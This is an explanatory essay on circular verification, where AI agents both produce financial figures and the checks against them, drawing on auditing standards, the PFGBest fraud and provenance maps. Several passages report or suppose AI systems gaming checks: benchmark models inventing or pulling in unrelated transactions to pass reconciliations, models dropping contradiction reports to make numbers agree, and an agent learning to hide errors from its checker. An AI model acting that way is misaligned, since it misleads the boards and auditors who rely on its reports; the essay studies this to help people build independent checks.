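# Circular verification: when AI-generated data is used to check AI-reported results

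## How a cross-check can become circular

A cross-check tests a reported result against a second source or procedure. An accountant might compare a sales figure with the bank statement, or a scientist might repeat a measurement with another instrument. This works because two separate sources rarely go wrong in the same way. Verification is circular when the cross-check depends on the result it tests, or on whatever produced that result, so it can pass because of the same error it was meant to catch. The problem is much older than AI, but it is easy to run into when AI systems write an organisation's reports and also produce the reconciliations, estimates and summaries that people check those reports against.

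Suppose a company sells kitchen equipment. Each quarter, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks largely on its own) reports the company's sales. A second agent compares that figure with the ledger, the company's accounting record, and lists any differences. An outside data vendor uses its own AI model to estimate the same sales. A third agent reads all three results and writes a one-page summary for the board. This quarter the report gives $50 million, the reconciliation finds no difference, the vendor estimates $49.6 million, and the board reads that three sources agree. Real sales were $46 million. The other $4 million is stock that the company shipped to distributors who may still return it, so it should not have been counted as sold yet.

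Finance departments can already buy much of this. *BlackLine Introduces Multi-Agent AI System Verity Prepare* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the general release of a multi-agent system that automates manual work in closing a company's books. Two months later, *Trintech Launches Three New AI Agents to Advance Governed Autonomous Finance* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) described another software maker's move from AI that offers insights to AI that does the work itself. *Too Much AI, Too Soon* (Malhotra, 2026) reported that active use of AI in finance rose from 30% in 2024 to 75% in 2026.

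The $4 million is a shared error, a mistake that appears in both the report and its cross-check. An individual error is one that only a single system makes. If the reporting agent had skipped a page of March invoices, the ledger would still have contained them and the reconciliation would have shown a gap. Comparing numbers is a good way to expose individual errors, but it can't expose shared ones. To know which kind a check could catch, the board would need each number's provenance, the record of where it came from and what people or programs did to it. In this example, the board has three similar numbers but no record of their provenance.

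### The morning paper

Wittgenstein describes a circular check in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks it by recalling a page of the timetable. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to an independent authority", and the mental image of the page cannot confirm the memory unless there is some way to test the image. He compares the check to someone buying several copies of the morning paper "to assure himself that what it said was true".

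The passage is part of an argument about whether a person could have a language that nobody else could understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that readers often mistake the passage for a point about unreliable memory. On the encyclopedia's reading, the problem is that there may never have been anything definite to remember, and a "memory" cannot create the fact it is supposed to confirm. The sales case is milder because real sales exist and someone could count them.

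Still, the newspaper comparison fits the sales case well. A second copy of the same paper would reveal printing errors in the first, such as a smudged line or a missing page, but not whether the story is true. Running the reporting agent twice is the same kind of check. A reader who buys two different newspapers may be no better off if both printed the same news agency's story, and this is harder to notice because the front pages look different.

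### Five ways a check comes to depend on the report

A cross-check can lose its independence through copied figures, a common source, common rules, related models or a common training target. Any of these could have let the $4 million figure pass the check.

The simplest way for a cross-check to become circular is copying. Suppose the reporting agent posts its $50 million total to the ledger as a single entry, and the reconciling agent compares the report with that entry. The two figures would match even if the total were wrong. The copying can also happen earlier, as when a check recalculates the total from subtotals that the reporting agent prepared. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners making charts with conversational AI, recommends placing a second view of the data beside each chart, provided that the two views don't share intermediate results. Even then, agreement shows only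 that the views are consistent, not that they are correct. The study also suggests that users will seldom notice the problem themselves, since the researchers saw only three attempts to verify data across 60 sessions.

Suppose the reconciling agent ignores the report and calculates the total from scratch, using the same shipping file as the reporting agent. The file lists the distributors' stock as sold, so both agents add correctly and get $50 million. This check is more useful than copying the reported total because it would catch an addition error, but it can't catch an error in the file. An outside vendor's data can have the same problem. If the vendor's model adjusts its estimates to fit the company's own sales announcements, its dataset is not really independent of the company. Financial auditors knew about this problem long before AI, and their standards generally give more weight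 to evidence from independent sources outside the company.

Two agents can read different records and still make the same error if they follow the same rule. For example, the finance department might tell both to count a sale when goods leave the warehouse. If one applies the rule to shipping records and the other to delivery invoices, both will include the $4 million. *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026) describes a similar problem in national statistical offices, which have begun to use AI to write and test new statistical methods. When the same tool builds both the method and its test, one mistake can enter both and cancel out, so that a wrong method appears to pass. Tam recommends comparing the method with something that people built independently of it, such as a published result, a historical dataset with known properties or a calculation done by hand.

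A subtler kind of circularity can arise when both agents run on related models, meaning models from one developer or built on one base model, even if the data and the written rules are separate. If one model misreads the clause in a distributor's contract that allows returns, the other is likely to misread it too. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) states that a model that verifies its own output cannot detect the errors it makes consistently.

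Tam treats independence as a matter of degree. A fresh session of the same AI system, without sight of the earlier reasoning, will catch slips that only needed a second look, but it keeps all the model's blind spots. A model from another provider or family removes the blind spots specific to one model, though the check still rests on AI reasoning, and Tam requires at least this degree of independence. The most reliable check relies on something other than AI, such as a human reviewer who had no role in the work or real data with a known answer. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a system that generates test questions for AI models, uses separate model families for the crucial roles. It also confines the AI verifier to shallow checks, such as whether a question is ambiguous, so that the verifier's own habits of reasoning are less likely to spread. How much changing providers helps is an empirical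 question, and measurements show that models from different developers share many mistakes.

A shared training target is probably the hardest dependence to see. The reporting agent and the vendor's model might come from different developers and use different data, but both developers might have rewarded their systems for figures that finance staff accepted without a query. Staff tend to query figures that are far from the forecast, so both systems learn to report figures close to it, and in a bad quarter both report figures that are too high. An inspector could check every data file and find no link between the systems, because the link is in what the training rewarded.

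A cross-check can have several of these dependences at once, and fixing one leaves the others in place. For example, replacing the reconciling agent's model with a rival company's does nothing about the $4 million if both agents still read the same shipping file.

### What a passed check is worth

A check can be useful without being perfectly independent. The usual measure of what a passed check adds is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of passing if the claim is true divided by the probability of passing if it is false. Multiplying the odds given to the claim before the check by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

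confidence after the check (as odds) = confidence before the check (as odds) × likelihood ratio

Suppose the board starts 80% sure the sales figure is right, which is odds of 4 to 1. The reconciling agent passes 95% of true figures and 10% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, so a pass raises the odds to 38 to 1, or about 97%.

Now suppose the checker inherits half of all errors. On half of the false figures it makes the same mistake as the report and always passes them. On the other half it works as before and passes 10%. Altogether it passes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 55% of false figures. The ratio drops to 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, and a pass now brings the board to only about 87%. The same sums are easier to follow as counts, for 1,000 reports of which 800 are true:

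| Checker | True figures passed | False figures passed | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherits no errors | 760 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 9.5 | 97% |
| Inherits half of all errors | 760 of 800 | 110 of 200 | 1.7 | 87% |
| Copies the report | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 1 | 80% |

A board that does not know the checker inherits errors will believe that about 1 in 40 passed figures is wrong, when the real rate is about 1 in 8. The board cannot detect the problem from the pass rate, because the compromised checker passes 870 reports where the sound one passes 780, which makes the reports appear to have improved. Testing the checker with deliberate mistakes may not reveal the problem either. If staff plant wrong totals only in the report, the checker cannot inherit them and will perform like the sound checker in the top row.

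A failed check keeps much of its value even when the checker inherits errors. When the sound checker rejects a figure, the figure is false 82% of the time. For the checker that inherits half of all errors, the rate is 69%, still far above the 20% that the board started with. So it makes sense to take a doubtful checker's disagreement fairly seriously but give its agreement little weight.

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out the same point for human beings. Goldman, a philosopher, asked whether a layperson should trust an expert more because other experts agree. When a second expert concurs, the likelihood ratio for the pair is the first expert's own ratio multiplied by this one:

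P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the follower adds no evidence, and neither do a hundred more followers. More surprisingly, Goldman shows that someone who goes along with the first expert only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds no evidence if that rate is the same for true claims as for false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The summarising agent in the sales example is close to being one. It may occasionally flag an odd figure, but it sees only the other systems' outputs, so its page should not count as a further source.

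Goldman describes two ways to avoid this circularity. The second expert can reach a conclusion without relying on the first, like another eyewitness to the same event. Or the second expert can listen to the first one's reasons, raise objections that the first never considered, and agree only after those objections fail. So a reconciling agent that reads the report can still provide a useful check if it would have objected to a false figure that the reporting agent believed.

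Philosophers disagree about what to assume when nobody knows how two sources are related. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, one may treat experts' opinions as independent and count how many experts hold each view. Goldman rejected this because people who work in one field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third parties. His reply looks even stronger for AI agents that share a shipping file or a base model. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects to Goldman that the principle that non-independent opinions add nothing is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Dependence does seem to carry information in at least one kind of case. If an engineer tested five data feeds and connected the reconciling agent to the best one, the agent's reliance on that feed is some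 evidence that the feed is good. But this is evidence about the feed's general quality, so a board that already knows how reliable the feed is learns nothing more from it about this quarter's $50 million.

These calculations assume a fixed share of inherited errors, but that share may change once AI systems pursue measurable targets on people's behalf. The checker that inherits half of all errors rejects 90 of the 200 false figures. Suppose developers reward the reporting agent for passing, and it learns to get those 90 right. The reports improve to 890 true figures in 1,000, but the checker accepts all 110 remaining false ones, so a pass no longer helps to tell true from false. The agent might also learn to turn the 90 into errors that the checker misses, which earns the same reward and may be easier. People who delegate work this way often see only the measured result. The AI alignment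 researcher Paul Christiano has taken this worry much further in stories of how AI could fail.

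## What financial auditing requires of independent evidence

Companies write their own accounts, so lenders and investors need some reason to believe the numbers. An auditor is an outside accountant who provides one by examining a company's records and giving an opinion on whether its financial statements are fair. Over the past century, auditors and their regulators have worked out detailed rules about when one source can support another. These rules are a good starting point for a board deciding how far to trust an AI cross-check.

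Some auditing rules concern the independence of the auditor, and others concern the independence of the evidence. An audit can have one without the other. A forged bank statement can fool an honest auditor who has no ties to the company, and an auditor who lacks independence may ignore a genuine one.

### Auditors who check their own work

Accountants' codes of ethics use the term self-review threat for the risk that accountants will not properly judge work they or their colleagues did earlier. Suppose a bookkeeper reads a distributor's contract, misses the clause that allows returns, and records a sale. If the same person later audits the accounts, they will probably read the contract the same way. They also have a reason not to look too closely, because finding the mistake would mean admitting to it.

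US law addresses this threat by separating the two jobs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, bars a public company's auditor from keeping its books. Regulations allow an exception only where the auditor can reasonably expect never to audit the results. A private company's auditor may do some bookkeeping if the company's managers take responsibility for it. The ban still leaves auditors under some pressure because companies pay for their own audits. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, auditors reported factories' pollution more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

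How the ban carries over to AI is not obvious. If one model kept the books and then audited them, it would probably misread the same clause twice, which is one part of the self-review problem. The other part is the bookkeeper's reluctance to admit a mistake, and it is less clear whether a model has anything like that. But the ban applies to audit firms, so it doesn't seem to cover a company and its auditor that each pay the same developer for access to the same model, since the auditor has not kept the company's books. An audit firm that ran its own bookkeeping agent for a client would have a much harder time defending itself.

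### Which evidence counts as more reliable

Auditors of US public companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee those audits. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, distinguishes the amount of evidence from its quality. Good evidence must be relevant to the specific claim being tested and reliable, which depends on where it came from and how the auditor got it. Better evidence reduces the need for corroboration, but more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, just as the reader in Wittgenstein's example cannot confirm a news story by buying more copies of the same morning paper.

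The standard gives some general rules about which evidence is more reliable. The table applies them to the kitchen equipment company.

| More reliable | Less reliable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable source that is independent of the company | Only sources inside the company | A distributor's own stock records, rather than the company's ledger |
| Company information under effective controls | Company information under weak controls | A ledger that the reporting agent cannot edit, rather than one that it can |
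| Evidence that the auditor obtains directly | Evidence that the auditor obtains indirectly | A contract that the distributor sends to the auditor, rather than one that the company forwards |
| Original documents | Copies, scans and converted files | The signed contract, rather than text that an AI tool extracted from it |

Regulators still need to prefer original documents. The web version of the UK Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) opens with a warning that an AI tool converted the page from a PDF, that no human checked the result, and that readers who want the official text should use the PDF.

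In the sales example, relevance matters at least as much as reliability. A carrier's delivery receipt is good evidence that ovens reached a distributor, but weak evidence that the sale was final. The $4 million figure could be wrong even if every receipt were genuine. An auditor testing whether the sales occurred, and looking for overstatement in particular, would therefore also need to read the contracts.

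AS 1105 also defines audit procedures, several of which resemble the AI cross-checks in the example. Recalculation tests only the arithmetic, which was correct. In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats a procedure that company staff carried out. This could expose a badly done reconciliation, but it would not help if the auditor started from the same faulty shipping file. Inquiry means asking knowledgeable people, and asking the company's own staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about an important figure. Asking the reporting agent whether its total was right would be very close to asking staff.

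### Outside data that arrives through the company

Auditors often receive outside evidence through the company they are auditing. For example, a carrier might email its delivery receipts to the company, which then forwards them to the auditor. Anyone at the company, or an AI agent with access to the folder, could have changed the files before they were forwarded. Paragraph .10A, a recent addition to AS 1105, covers electronic information of this kind. It applies to fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so for a calendar-year company it first applies to the 2026 accounts.

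The auditor must understand where the company got the information and how it received, stored, processed and changed it. The auditor must also test whether the company modified the information, or test the company's controls over it. Commenters on the rule asked for guidance about this testing, and the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) made it less demanding. Inspectors will not object if the auditor does no separate tests after concluding that the possibility of changes that would make the information unreliable is no more than remote. The auditor bases this conclusion on the risk of error in the account, the importance of the information and the results of other work, such as the inquiries into its source.

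Paragraph .10A would help against an agent that edited the carrier's receipts, but it would help less with the outside vendor. The vendor's file could reach the auditor unaltered and pass every test for tampering, even if the vendor's model had fitted its estimates to the company's own announcements. The duty to understand the source might reveal this, but .10A doesn't specify how far the auditor must go. An auditor might check only the vendor's name and the security of the download, without asking what data the vendor's model uses. If the auditor buys the data directly, .10A does not apply, because the data didn't come through the company.

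AS 1105 is stricter about a company's specialists, the people or firms it employs or hires for expertise outside accounting, such as property valuers. The auditor must assess whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgement, for example through pay or ownership. The auditor must also test any company data the specialist used and evaluate the outside data, main assumptions and methods. If the company had hired the vendor as a specialist, an auditor who followed these steps would probably discover that the estimate depended on the company's announcements. These requirements are the closest the standard comes to a rule against circular verification, but they cover only specialists who work for the company.

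### Estimates as a check

An auditor who compares reported sales with the vendor's estimate is performing an analytical procedure, which tests a figure against the value expected from other data. An auditor might also multiply the number of ovens shipped by the average price and investigate if the result is far from reported sales.

A separate US standard, AS 2305, covers analytical procedures that auditors use as direct evidence about an amount. Before relying on the result, auditors must test the controls over the underlying data or find another way to support its completeness and accuracy. The data is more reliable if it comes from independent sources outside the company, from a variety of sources, or from records that auditors have already tested. Data from inside the company is more reliable if its source is independent of the people responsible for the amount under audit. For example,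 a warehouse manager's count is better than one from a sales manager whose bonus is at stake. An auditor could apply the same test to AI agents by asking whether the warehouse figures come from the agent that reports sales or from another agent that reads the same file.

The vendor's estimate of $49.6 million is less than 1% below the reported figure, so an auditor would probably not investigate the gap. But the estimate may be this close only because the vendor's model was trained on the company's announcements. Suppose another vendor counts what distributors sell to shops and restaurants, and puts the company's sales between $43 million and $48 million. This estimate is much rougher but more useful, because it would show the auditor that something is wrong with the reported $50 million.

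### Asking the third party directly

In a confirmation, the auditor writes to a third party, such as a bank or a customer, asking it to confirm a balance or the terms of a deal. The third party must reply to the auditor directly and in writing, so a letter that the company forwards does not qualify.

AS 2310, in the version that applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, generally requires auditors to confirm cash that third parties hold and money that customers owe, or else look directly at the third party's own records. Auditors must select the items, send the requests and receive the replies themselves. If they use an intermediary, such as an electronic confirmation service, they must consider whether someone could intercept or alter the messages, and whether the company could override the service's controls. The rules for auditing private companies are becoming similar.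 WICPA's *New AICPA standard enhances audit procedures* (2026) described a new requirement from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants to confirm cash held by third parties, unless certain conditions exist.

Confirmation would work well for the kitchen equipment company if the auditor asked a distributor both how much it owed and whether it could return unsold stock. The answers should reveal the $4 million. If asked only how much it owed, the distributor might confirm the whole invoice, since it did receive the goods.

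### The PFGBest fraud

The collapse of Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker that traded as PFGBest, shows why auditors insist on sending requests directly. The firm was supposed to keep its customers' money in separate bank accounts. In 2012 it reported that one account at U.S. Bank held more than $220 million, when it held about $5 million. Russell Wasendorf, the firm's founder, had been stealing from customers for nearly twenty years.

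Wasendorf forged the bank statements with Photoshop, Excel, a scanner and ordinary office printers. When auditors began to write to banks to confirm balances, he rented a post office box in the bank's name and printed its address on the forged statements. The auditors took the address from the statements and posted their forms to it. Wasendorf collected each form, typed in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and posted it back. The auditors appeared to have two sources that agreed, a bank statement and a letter from the bank, but both came from the man whose accounts they were checking.

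In 2011 one form did reach the real bank, which reported a balance of about $7 million. A forged correction for more than $200 million arrived soon afterwards, and the examiners accepted it, treating the discrepancy as a clerical error rather than a sign that something was wrong. AS 1105 now requires auditors to do the work needed to resolve such a conflict. In this case, calling the bank on a number that didn't come from the firm's papers would probably have been enough.

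The fraud ended when the National Futures Association, the industry body that oversaw the firm, replaced paper forms with an electronic service in 2012. The service requested the same balance as the paper form had, but it sent the request straight to the bank using its own contact details instead of an address supplied by Wasendorf. Wasendorf had to authorise the service to ask about his accounts. He eventually did so, and within days he attempted suicide and left a signed confession. He survived, and a judge sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

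A company's AI agent can end up in Wasendorf's position without anyone intending it, for example if the reporting agent supplies the link to the bank's data feed or can edit the folder where the bank's files arrive. A reply from the correct address can be circular too. Suppose a distributor uses an AI agent to answer confirmation requests, and the agent looks up the balance on the invoice that the company sent. The auditor would then receive a genuine third-party reply that repeats the company's own figure.

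### When the outside source is an AI product

AS 1105 has no rule for cases where the vendor's estimate comes entirely from an AI model that the company and the auditor also use. The standard favors sources that are independent of the company, and the vendor may have no ties of ownership, pay or contract with the company. Yet the shared model could misread the same documents in the same way for all three. An SEC document on the amendments that introduced .10A says that they do not address specific matters relating to AI, although their general principles are supposed to adapt as technology changes.

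Many other countries base their auditing rules on international standards, which are now under revision. On 5 August, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) released drafts of three of them: ISA 330 on how auditors respond to risks, ISA 500 on evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. The consultation runs until 15 December 2026, so the wording may still change. The Australian board's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026) summarises the key changes and includes nothing about a shared model as a loss of independence. The topic is also missing from a list by New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) of technology matters that the drafters took into account.

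Several of the proposals could still help an auditor worried about a shared model. The draft of ISA 500 would require auditors to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, not just consider it, as they must now. The tests of reliability include accuracy, completeness, authenticity, credibility and absence of bias, and auditors would choose the ones that matter for their purpose. An estimate can be authentic and complete but still biased towards the company's forecast. The draft of ISA 330 would also forbid auditors from designing their work in a way that favours corroborating evidence. This seems to me the most useful proposal, because an auditor who picks one model to check another, knowing that the two usually agree, is arguably favouring corroborating evidence.

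The draft of ISA 520 would do less. It would require auditors to form an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement and to set a limit on the difference they accept without investigation. The vendor's $49.6 million would pass easily, because neither requirement detects an error that the expectation shares with the report.

Another proposal could make the problem worse for some accounts. Auditors must currently do some direct testing of every material type of transaction and balance, however low the risk. The draft of ISA 330 would drop this requirement and let auditors rely on testing the company's controls alone in some lower-risk cases. If the control is an AI agent that reconciles figures from another AI agent, an auditor could confirm that it runs every month and flags differences correctly without ever looking at an underlying document. Auditors would usually still test sales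 directly, unlike some lower-risk accounts, because they normally presume that revenue carries a significant risk of fraud, and the draft does not allow them to rely on controls alone for significant risks.

The gap over shared models may come partly from how the rules divide the subject. The evidence standards cover information from the company and outside sources, while the quality management standards cover the audit firm's own tools. A model shared by the company, an outside source and the audit firm falls under both, so an auditor could follow each set of rules without ever considering them together. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* describes a series of four guides on AI tools, which apply the quality management standards and add no new requirements. The first explains what an AI tool is, its life cycle and how firms should assess its risks. The other three,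 on choosing tools before deployment, using them during an audit and monitoring them afterwards, are due in 2027.

One reason not to write a specific rule is that, as the IAASB concluded, general principles would last longer than rules about a particular technology. Participants in its discussions seem to have broadly agreed. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026), which drew on 243 participants, describes the existing quality management standards as a strong foundation that needs more practical clarity. Another reason is that a ban on shared models might be unworkable, since a small number of developers supply most of the leading models. But a principle helps only if somebody thinks to apply it. A modest rule could require auditors to record which model produced each important piece of evidence, wherever they can find out, and to explain why they relied on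 two pieces from the same model.

### The dispute over whether AI can audit AI

Some accountants think that no arrangement of AI checkers is sufficient. *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, starts from the audit opinion that became standard after the crash of 1929 and lists the conditions that make such an opinion trustworthy: the auditor must be independent, have unrestricted access to the records and apply a standard set by someone outside the company. The article argues that AI developers meet none of these conditions because they decide what "reliable" means, train the model to meet that definition, test the model and report the results. An auditor should therefore treat an AI system's account of its own reliability like a representation from management, a claim that still needs evidence.

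I think this is right about a model's statements about itself, but the article breaks its own rule by quoting, as support for its argument, chatbots that agreed their users could not fully verify them. Those statements are unaudited representations too. The claim that developers do all the evaluation is also too strong, since outside groups test leading models and audit firms can test a tool before their staff use it. The better objection is that a general test may not cover the auditor's specific task. A high score on a public benchmark is little evidence that a model will find return clauses in contracts for kitchen equipment.

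The UK regulator, the FRC, is more accepting of AI reviewers. It suggests that one language model can review another's work, since different models may have different capabilities and biases. It says even the same model can provide a "meaningful review" of its earlier output if the new prompt gives it different priorities. This is plausible for simple mistakes, but as Tam pointed out, a model has the same blind spots when it reviews its own work. The FRC also recommends human oversight and simple rule-based checks alongside AI review.

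The two sides are partly discussing different things. The Accounting Today article is about whether anyone has certified the system, while the FRC's advice is about catching faults in a particular piece of work. The article names omission, fabrication and instability as the failures that should worry an accountant. An accountant can detect instability, where the same facts produce different answers, by running the model several times, and can expose an invented tax ruling by trying to look it up. Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to look up, and a second model may leave out the same thing.

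An AI check can still be much better than the human check it replaces. Suppose the company has 2,000 contracts, and the reporting agent has missed a return clause in five of them. A human auditor who reads 40 contracts at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the five. In practice the auditor would do better, because auditors often pick out the largest or strangest items, and $4 million of stock is likely to be in large contracts. A different AI model that reads all 2,000 contracts, and finds 80% of the clauses the reporting agent missed, should find about four. The same model as the reporting agent, with similar instructions, might find none.

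According to the FRC, it may be reasonable to tolerate a higher chance of faulty output from an AI tool if using it would reduce the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion by much more than the alternatives. The FRC also warns that AI can produce results for every item in a population while being less conclusive about each one than traditional testing. Another of its examples is close to the problem of shared errors. An auditor asks an AI tool to assess a company's controls one by one and then combine the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses the controls have in common, so the tool may overstate how well they work together. The FRC presents this as a badly specified task, but an auditor could make the same mistake when combining the results of several AI checkers.

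To avoid circular verification, the auditor needs to know what the checkers have in common, which can be difficult to find out. The AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* recommends that AI tools produce an audit trail of the data they used and the logic they applied. Without an explanation of both, auditors may be unable to challenge the figures in a company's report. An auditor could use this trail to discover that two agents read the same shipping file. It would be less useful for finding out what the models learned in training, because audit firms usually cannot obtain the training data, as the FRC notes.

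## Tracing where the checking data came from

Two checks can look unrelated on a board's summary page and still draw on the same file. A provenance map, which is a table or diagram that traces the report and each of its checks to the original source of their information, shows whether they do. Auditors already do part of this tracing under paragraph .10A, which requires them to ask how outside information passed through the company. A provenance map also has to cover how the outside source produced that information.

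### Drawing a provenance map

1. Write down the claim, then list every input to the reported figure and to the check. Rules, prompts and AI models belong on the list as well as data files, because any of them can carry the same mistake into both.
2. Follow each input back until the trail reaches a recorded event, meaning something that happened in the world and left a record at the time, such as a warehouse scan, a bank payment or a signed contract.
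3. Mark every step that an AI system carried out, with the name of the model, and note which systems could edit the data at that step.
4. Mark every point where the report's path and the check's path meet.

In the sales example, the claim is that distributors bought $50 million of equipment and cannot return it. The data behind the report starts with a worker scanning ovens as they leave the warehouse. The warehouse software copies the scans into the shipping file and lists every oven as sold, which introduces the $4 million. The reporting agent then multiplies quantities by prices and posts the total to the ledger. The table traces six checks back in the same way, including three that the board never saw.

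| Check | Where its information came from | Where it meets the report's path | Could it catch the $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation with the ledger | The total that the reporting agent posted | The reporting agent's total | No |
| Vendor's estimate of $49.6 million | Freight records, which the vendor's model adjusts to fit the company's announcements | The company's announcements | No |
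| One-page summary for the board | The report, the reconciliation and the vendor's estimate | The report itself | No |
| Fresh calculation by another agent | The shipping file | The shipping file | No |
| Count of distributors' own sales, $43–48 million | Distributors' invoices to shops and restaurants | Only at the ovens themselves | Yes, roughly |
| Distributor's letter about returns | The distributor's signed contract | Only at the deal itself | Yes |

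None of the three checks that the board relied on holds up, because in each case the report and the checking data trace back to a common point. A mistake that enters at or before that point affects both, so each check can catch only mistakes that enter the report's path afterwards.

Some meeting points hardly matter. If both paths use the same table of exchange rates, and the company sells almost everything in dollars, an error in that table could not produce a $4 million gap. A check can also be useless even when the map shows no meeting points. A carrier's delivery receipts may have no connection to the shipping file, but they can't verify a claim about final sales because they only record deliveries. This is why the procedure starts with writing down the claim.

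Agents can cite a document for every number they report, but the citation can be wrong even when the number is right. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements from fictional companies, mixed with plausible but irrelevant documents, and asked for accounting entries with sources. For Gemini 3 Flash, the model studied most closely, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents. Firmer instructions about citing lowered that rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. Stronger models may well do better. But checking the number doesn't reveal a wrong citation, so file histories and access logs are a safer basis for tracing the data, with the agents' citations as leads to follow up.

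### Reconciliations and the power to edit both sides

A shop can check its till against its bank statement because the cashier cannot edit the bank's records. Suppose instead that one AI agent can write to both the company's sales ledger and its separate record of what distributors owe. The reconciliation would show a difference of zero whether both records were right all along or the agent had changed one to match the other.

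Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, ran into a version of this problem in 2025. In its benchmark, AccountingBench, AI models closed a year of monthly books for a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and Penrose compared the results with those of a human accountant. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but the gap later grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models miscategorized some transactions, recorded others before they understood the source data, and then struggled to correct their earlier entries.

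The models consistently passed the benchmark's reconciliation checks throughout. A Hacker News discussion, copied on the website's front page, quotes Penrose's explanation that models could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. Commenters pointed out that human bookkeepers do it too, and accountants call it a plug entry. A plug entry makes a reconciliation worse than useless because it removes a difference that would have led someone to the original mistake.

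These were 2025 models, and basic bookkeeping by AI has since improved. In a newer test by Digits, which sells accounting software, the best of the leading models classified transactions with 87% accuracy when given extra context. None of the 19 models in the company's earlier test had exceeded 70%, according to Public Accountant. Better classification leaves fewer gaps for a model to fill, but it doesn't show how the model will handle those that remain.

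Tumpati and colleagues have more direct evidence on that question. A program compared each model's balance sheet with the one its own accounting entries implied, gave the model a list of the differences, and allowed one revision. In three model families, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. The researchers had also planted contradictions in some bundles, where the right response was to report the contradiction and not produce a balance sheet. On these bundles, correct identification of the contradiction fell after the same feedback, by 17 points for Qwen 3 235B and 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash's drop of 13 points could have been due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that a list of differences pushes a model towards making the numbers agree and away from checking whether the documents conflict.

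Qwen 3 235B and Haiku 4.5 are not leading models now, but Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a related weakness found when testing newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can spot a discrepancy early in its work, then leave it out of the final accounting entry or contradict it there.

For the kitchen equipment company, the most useful document may be the list of who can edit each record. If the reporting agent can write to both records, the board should treat their agreement as one more statement by that agent. The board can also ask for the list of differences before any adjustments, and for the entries that closed them. It is normal for a reconciliation to start with 37 differences and end with none, but each closing entry needs a supporting document that the agent could not have written.

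### Outside datasets that contain model output

A vendor of outside data usually sees only part of a market and estimates the rest, and its file may not show which figures are estimates. This can weaken even the count of distributors' own sales, which the map did not rule out. Suppose real sales are $46 million and the company announced $50 million. The vendor has invoices for distributors that account for 60% of real sales, or $27.6 million, and fills in the other 40% with a model that learned from the company's announcements. The model supplies 40% of the announced $50 million, or $20 million. The total of $47.6 million hides $1.6 million of the $4 million error, although most of the data is genuine.

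AI-generated labels are harder to notice because they describe real events. A distributor's invoice might include the letters "SOR", for "sale or return", and an AI system that categorizes invoices might record it as a plain sale. The vendor can still truthfully say that its data comes from actual invoices. Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* describes a study of 5,000 annual reports in which AI had a 9.19% error rate even when the reports were in a structured digital format. Two vendors whose models follow the same extraction rules may make the same errors.

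Survey answers can also come from models, sometimes deliberately. Researchers who want a quick estimate of public opinion can repeatedly ask a model to answer as a randomly chosen person from some country, instead of surveying real people. A company could likewise ask a model to answer as restaurant managers to estimate how many ovens they bought.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether several simulators of this kind can check each other. The study ran six simulators from four model families on 60 questions in 12 countries where real surveys had already recorded people's answers. All six simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Averaging their answers removes the errors specific to each simulator but leaves the shared part, so the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls by only about a quarter (√0.58 is about 0.76).

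Disagreement between simulators is some evidence that an estimate is invalid. Given one valid and one invalid estimate (off by more than ten percentage points) for a single country, the simulators disagreed more about the invalid one 71% of the time. For differences between two countries, this rose to 87%, because about two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country and cancels when one country is subtracted from another. But agreement was still a poor guarantee of validity. Among the differences that Zerhoudi could clearly judge, 63.7% were invalid, and excluding the fifth with the most disagreement only lowered this to 54.8%.

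Comparing growth rates might help the board for the same reason. If a vendor's model always runs 5% too high, its estimate of growth since last quarter can still be right, and a sudden $4 million would stand out. This won't work if the model's estimates follow each new announcement, because their error then changes with the company's.

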